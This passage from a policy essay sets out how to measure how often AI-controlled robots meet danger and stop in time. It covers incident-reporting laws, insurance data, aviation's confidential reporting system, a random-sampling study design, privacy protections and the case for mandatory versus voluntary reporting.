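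Workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain industries must also submit detailed injury forms, as BlueHive's *Q1 2026 OSHA Regulatory Updates* explains. The annual summary form includes the total hours that employees worked. Adding a box for robot-hours would provide the missing denominator for these workplaces.

China had no law requiring AI-specific incident reports for humanoids as of May 2026, when Mengesha and colleagues found such reporting laws only in the EU, California and New York. The two American laws concern catastrophic risks from the largest AI developers. A committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards in early 2026 that includes safety and ethics, but technical standards don't oblige a rental company to report a kick. The recall rules are a poor substitute, because a show robot that a business rents out may not count as a consumer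 product.

Even a filed report may never reach researchers. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Act does not require authorities to combine or publish incident reports. Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 EU countries had fully designated their AI Act authorities by June 2026.

### What insurers could see

Insurers have a financial reason to collect data that regulators don't ask for. They normally set commercial premiums using past claims, equipment records and operating controls, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*. For robots they have few past claims, and the risk varies by site and software version. To price that risk well, an insurer would need the hours of use for each site and version, which are also needed to calculate a base rate.

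Some companies already sell this kind of monitoring. YAS's *Robots and humanoids, finally insurable* advertises a live risk score for each robot, calculated from its operating data, and mentions 100 patrol robots in service. YAS argues that traditional insurance assumes "a base rate that holds for a year", which robots don't have. YAS has a commercial interest in this argument, but weekly software updates do make last year's claims a weak guide to current risk. (Re)in Asia's *Zurich, YAS partner on embedded insurance for commercial robots* (2026) reports that the insurer Zurich joined YAS in June 2026 to cover repair costs and injuries or damage to others.

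Insurance contracts can also supply a rough denominator. The Chinese insurer CPIC, for example, knows how many days of humanoid cover it has sold, but not how many hours the robots worked. According to PYMNTS, a single AXIS programme covers both injuries from navigation and perception failures and damage from hacked robots. If AXIS recorded the cause of each claim, its records would eventually provide a measured ratio to compare with Failure First's guess of 60 accidental unsafe acts to one successful attack.

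Claims will still miss most events. A manager quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* mentions a robot that "bumped into a person while walking", and few people would claim for a bump. zhangxinyue (2025) quotes a commentator who says that most liability policies cover only physical injuries. Many American policies may not cover AI damage, and an insurer that excludes robot accidents has little reason to count them. PYMNTS reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability cover, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

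According to a headline in (Re)in Asia's *Humanoid Robots*, an insurance body in China will introduce model clauses for humanoid robot policies. If those clauses defined an accident the same way for every insurer and required customers to report operating hours, insurers could compare their claims and pool their records.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 so that such warnings would reach other airlines too.

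Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report things that went wrong to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA, which can't punish pilots, runs it. Analysts read each report, sometimes phone the sender, and remove names before adding it to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

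ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year and is very good at revealing new kinds of danger, but it can't provide a rate because people choose what to report, and the waiver encourages them to report rule violations in particular. Suppose a similar system for robots received 300 reports of arms nearly hitting someone, from a fleet that worked two million hours. The true rate would be 500 per million hours if people reported 30% of these events, but 15,000 if they reported 1%.

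NASA later tried to measure rates by choosing which pilots to survey. Between 2001 and 2004, its interviewers phoned more than 20,000 pilots and asked how often particular events had happened to them in the past 60 days and how many hours they had flown. This gave both a numerator and a denominator for each rate. In 2007 NASA refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines, and published an edited version only after Congress objected. A National Academies committee then found flaws in the survey's questions and sampling, and advised against using the public data to measure trends.

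The idea is still good for robots. Interviewers could phone randomly chosen owners each week and ask how often they had to stop the robot or move someone out of its way. The answers would capture these interventions, which a robot's log may record as ordinary stops. They would leave out any danger the owner didn't notice, so measuring p requires a study of the scenes themselves.

### A study that would measure p and s

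Mengesha and colleagues recommend a fixed form for questions about AI incidents: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For p in homes, the question could be "Among ordinary instructions given to household robots controlled by a foundation model, how many coincide with dangerous surroundings per quarter?"

The definition of "dangerous" shouldn't depend on how well the robot behaved. A workable test is whether a robot would endanger someone or something if it carried out the instruction in the usual way, without reacting to anything. The test should cover the whole task, so that a toddler who wanders in halfway through counts. The researchers should publish this definition and their severity scale before they see any data.

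An outside body should choose episodes at random from a full year of company logs, sampling homes, shops, warehouses and hospital wards separately. Each night, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone later edited or deleted an entry. The researchers should report how many companies and households refused to take part, since careful owners may be more willing to volunteer.

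Two independent raters watch each clip up to the moment before the robot or a person reacts, and judge whether it is dangerous. Clips of uneventful tasks end at random points so that raters can't infer danger from where a clip stops. Different raters then watch the rest and judge whether anything stopped the act in time. The first raters don't see the outcome because people who know that a task ended well are likely to judge it less dangerous. Staff can mix in staged clips to test the raters. If the raters spot 180 of 200 staged dangers, the analyst divides the estimate of p by 0.9.

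*Checking for missed events.* Checking a random sample of unflagged episodes, as described earlier for p, also corrects the estimate of s. The software could flag emergency stops, unexpected contact or someone shouting. Suppose that the robots in one setting receive a million instructions:

| | Instructions | Clips reviewed | Dangerous clips found | Estimated dangers | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
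| Flagged | 20,000 | 4,000 | 160 | 800 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 18,000 | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 164 | 1,018 | 700 |

The estimate of p is about one in 1,000. The estimate of s is 700 out of 1,018, or 69%, whereas the flagged clips alone would have given 88%. Because the raters found only four dangers among the unflagged clips, s could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 81%.

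At ten seconds a clip, two raters would need about 120 hours in total, which would cost around $6,000 at $50 an hour. At a minute a clip, the cost would be about $37,000. Either sum is small for a company that sells thousands of robots, but secure systems and legal agreements would probably cost more than the raters.

A robot's own cameras can't record a child standing behind it. Researchers could put separate cameras in a few dozen consenting homes and workplaces for a week each, and count the dangers that the robots' video missed. They should also compare the robots' logs with insurance claims and hospital records to find injuries that happened while a robot was offline.

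Each dangerous event needs at least this record:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time and serial number | Matching the event to claims and hospital records |
| Setting, and who or what was within reach | Estimating p for each kind of place |
| The instruction, and who or what gave it | Separating ordinary use from attacks |
| Software version, and whether a model, a stored movement or a remote operator was in control | Keeping different robots apart |
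| The danger, with scores for severity and likelihood | Applying strict or loose definitions later |
| What stopped the act, if anything | Estimating s |
| Harm to people, animals or property | Estimating h |
| Any sign of malfunction or intrusion | Assigning the event to the right category |

For anyone to calculate a rate, companies would also have to publish the total hours their robots spent moving and the number of instructions the robots received, broken down by setting, software version and type of control.

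### Privacy, secrecy and lawsuits

*Homes.* A robot that records enough to measure p also records its owners' private lives. Perlo and colleagues warn that mobile robots can collect far more than a fixed camera or microphone, and that governments or companies could misuse the data to monitor people. Having people review the recordings adds the risk of leaks. In 2022, journalists reported that images from test versions of a robot vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up on social media after contract workers received them for labelling.

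To protect privacy, the robot could blur faces and bodies before any image leaves the home, though a rater may then be unable to tell a doll from a baby. Raters could work in a secure room without phones and see only short clips. Owners should be able to delete a clip before anyone sees it, as long as the study counts the deletions. Researchers would also need a rule for urgent cases, such as a clip that shows a continuing danger to a child, in which warning the family should come before confidentiality.

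Published counts are easier to protect than the clips that raters watch. Differential privacy adds a random number to each count, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular household had an event. If each household can add at most one event, the random number typically has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, that is about 3, which hardly matters for a count of 1,000 but makes a small firm's count of two useless. The method does not protect the clips themselves.

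Companies may treat hours of use as a trade secret, because they reveal how well a product sells and which customers don't use it. Companies could give their figures to a trusted third party that publishes only the industry total. They could also hide their individual figures from the third party. Each pair of companies would agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel out in the total. This needs at least three companies, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. An industry total would be enough to estimate p, but it would hide a dangerous manufacturer among safe ones, so a regulator should see the separate figures.

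A company that studies its near misses creates evidence that an injured person's lawyer can later use. It may also have to report what it finds, because American consumer-product law and the EU's Machinery Regulation both require reports once a company has reason to believe that its product is dangerous. A company that never looks can more easily say that it didn't know. American hospitals had a similar problem, and a 2005 law lets them send safety reports to approved organisations while keeping those reports out of most lawsuits. A robot scheme could protect the raters' analysis in the same way, but it should leave the original logs available to courts so that companies can't use the scheme to hide evidence from the people they injured.

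Tens of thousands of small businesses rent out robots in China, and few could run a reporting department. The maker could do most of the reporting, because a robot can record its own hours in motion and send the total once a month. The rental company would then have to report only injuries and the type of venue.

An operator can lower its reported near-miss rate by calling an emergency stop "normal operation" or by blaming the owner for misuse. No definition will prevent this completely. Random sampling by outsiders helps because the raters also see the uneventful episodes, including those the operator chose not to report.

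### Mandatory or voluntary?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can argue that the companies with the best records are the most likely to volunteer. Waymo publishes its mileage, and most of its competitors don't. A voluntary scheme also makes an honest company look worse than a silent one, while a legal duty applies to both. Opponents reply that compulsory reports tend to contain the legal minimum, and that a regulator may write a poor definition into law before anyone understands the technology. California required disengagement reports for years before dropping them. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee reports, since British employers file only about half of the injury reports they should.

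Voluntary reporting suits near misses best. Usually only the people present know that a near miss happened, so a regulator can't check whether an operator has reported them all, and penalties would mainly lead staff to keep quiet. Outsiders can, however, check reported hours of use and serious injuries against the robot's logs, insurance claims and hospital records. It makes sense to require reports of hours and injuries by law, to collect near misses confidentially as ASRS does, and to estimate p and s from random samples.

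The EU has the clearest opportunity to collect the missing data. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act. Article 72 makes providers monitor their products after sale, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify a method for analysing the data. The Commission could also use the new requirements to require records of robot-hours by setting and software version. In the United States, NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety, already monitors robot injuries and plans to develop risk profiles for robot applications with employers. It could run a study to collect the data in warehouses and factories, but homes are outside its remit.
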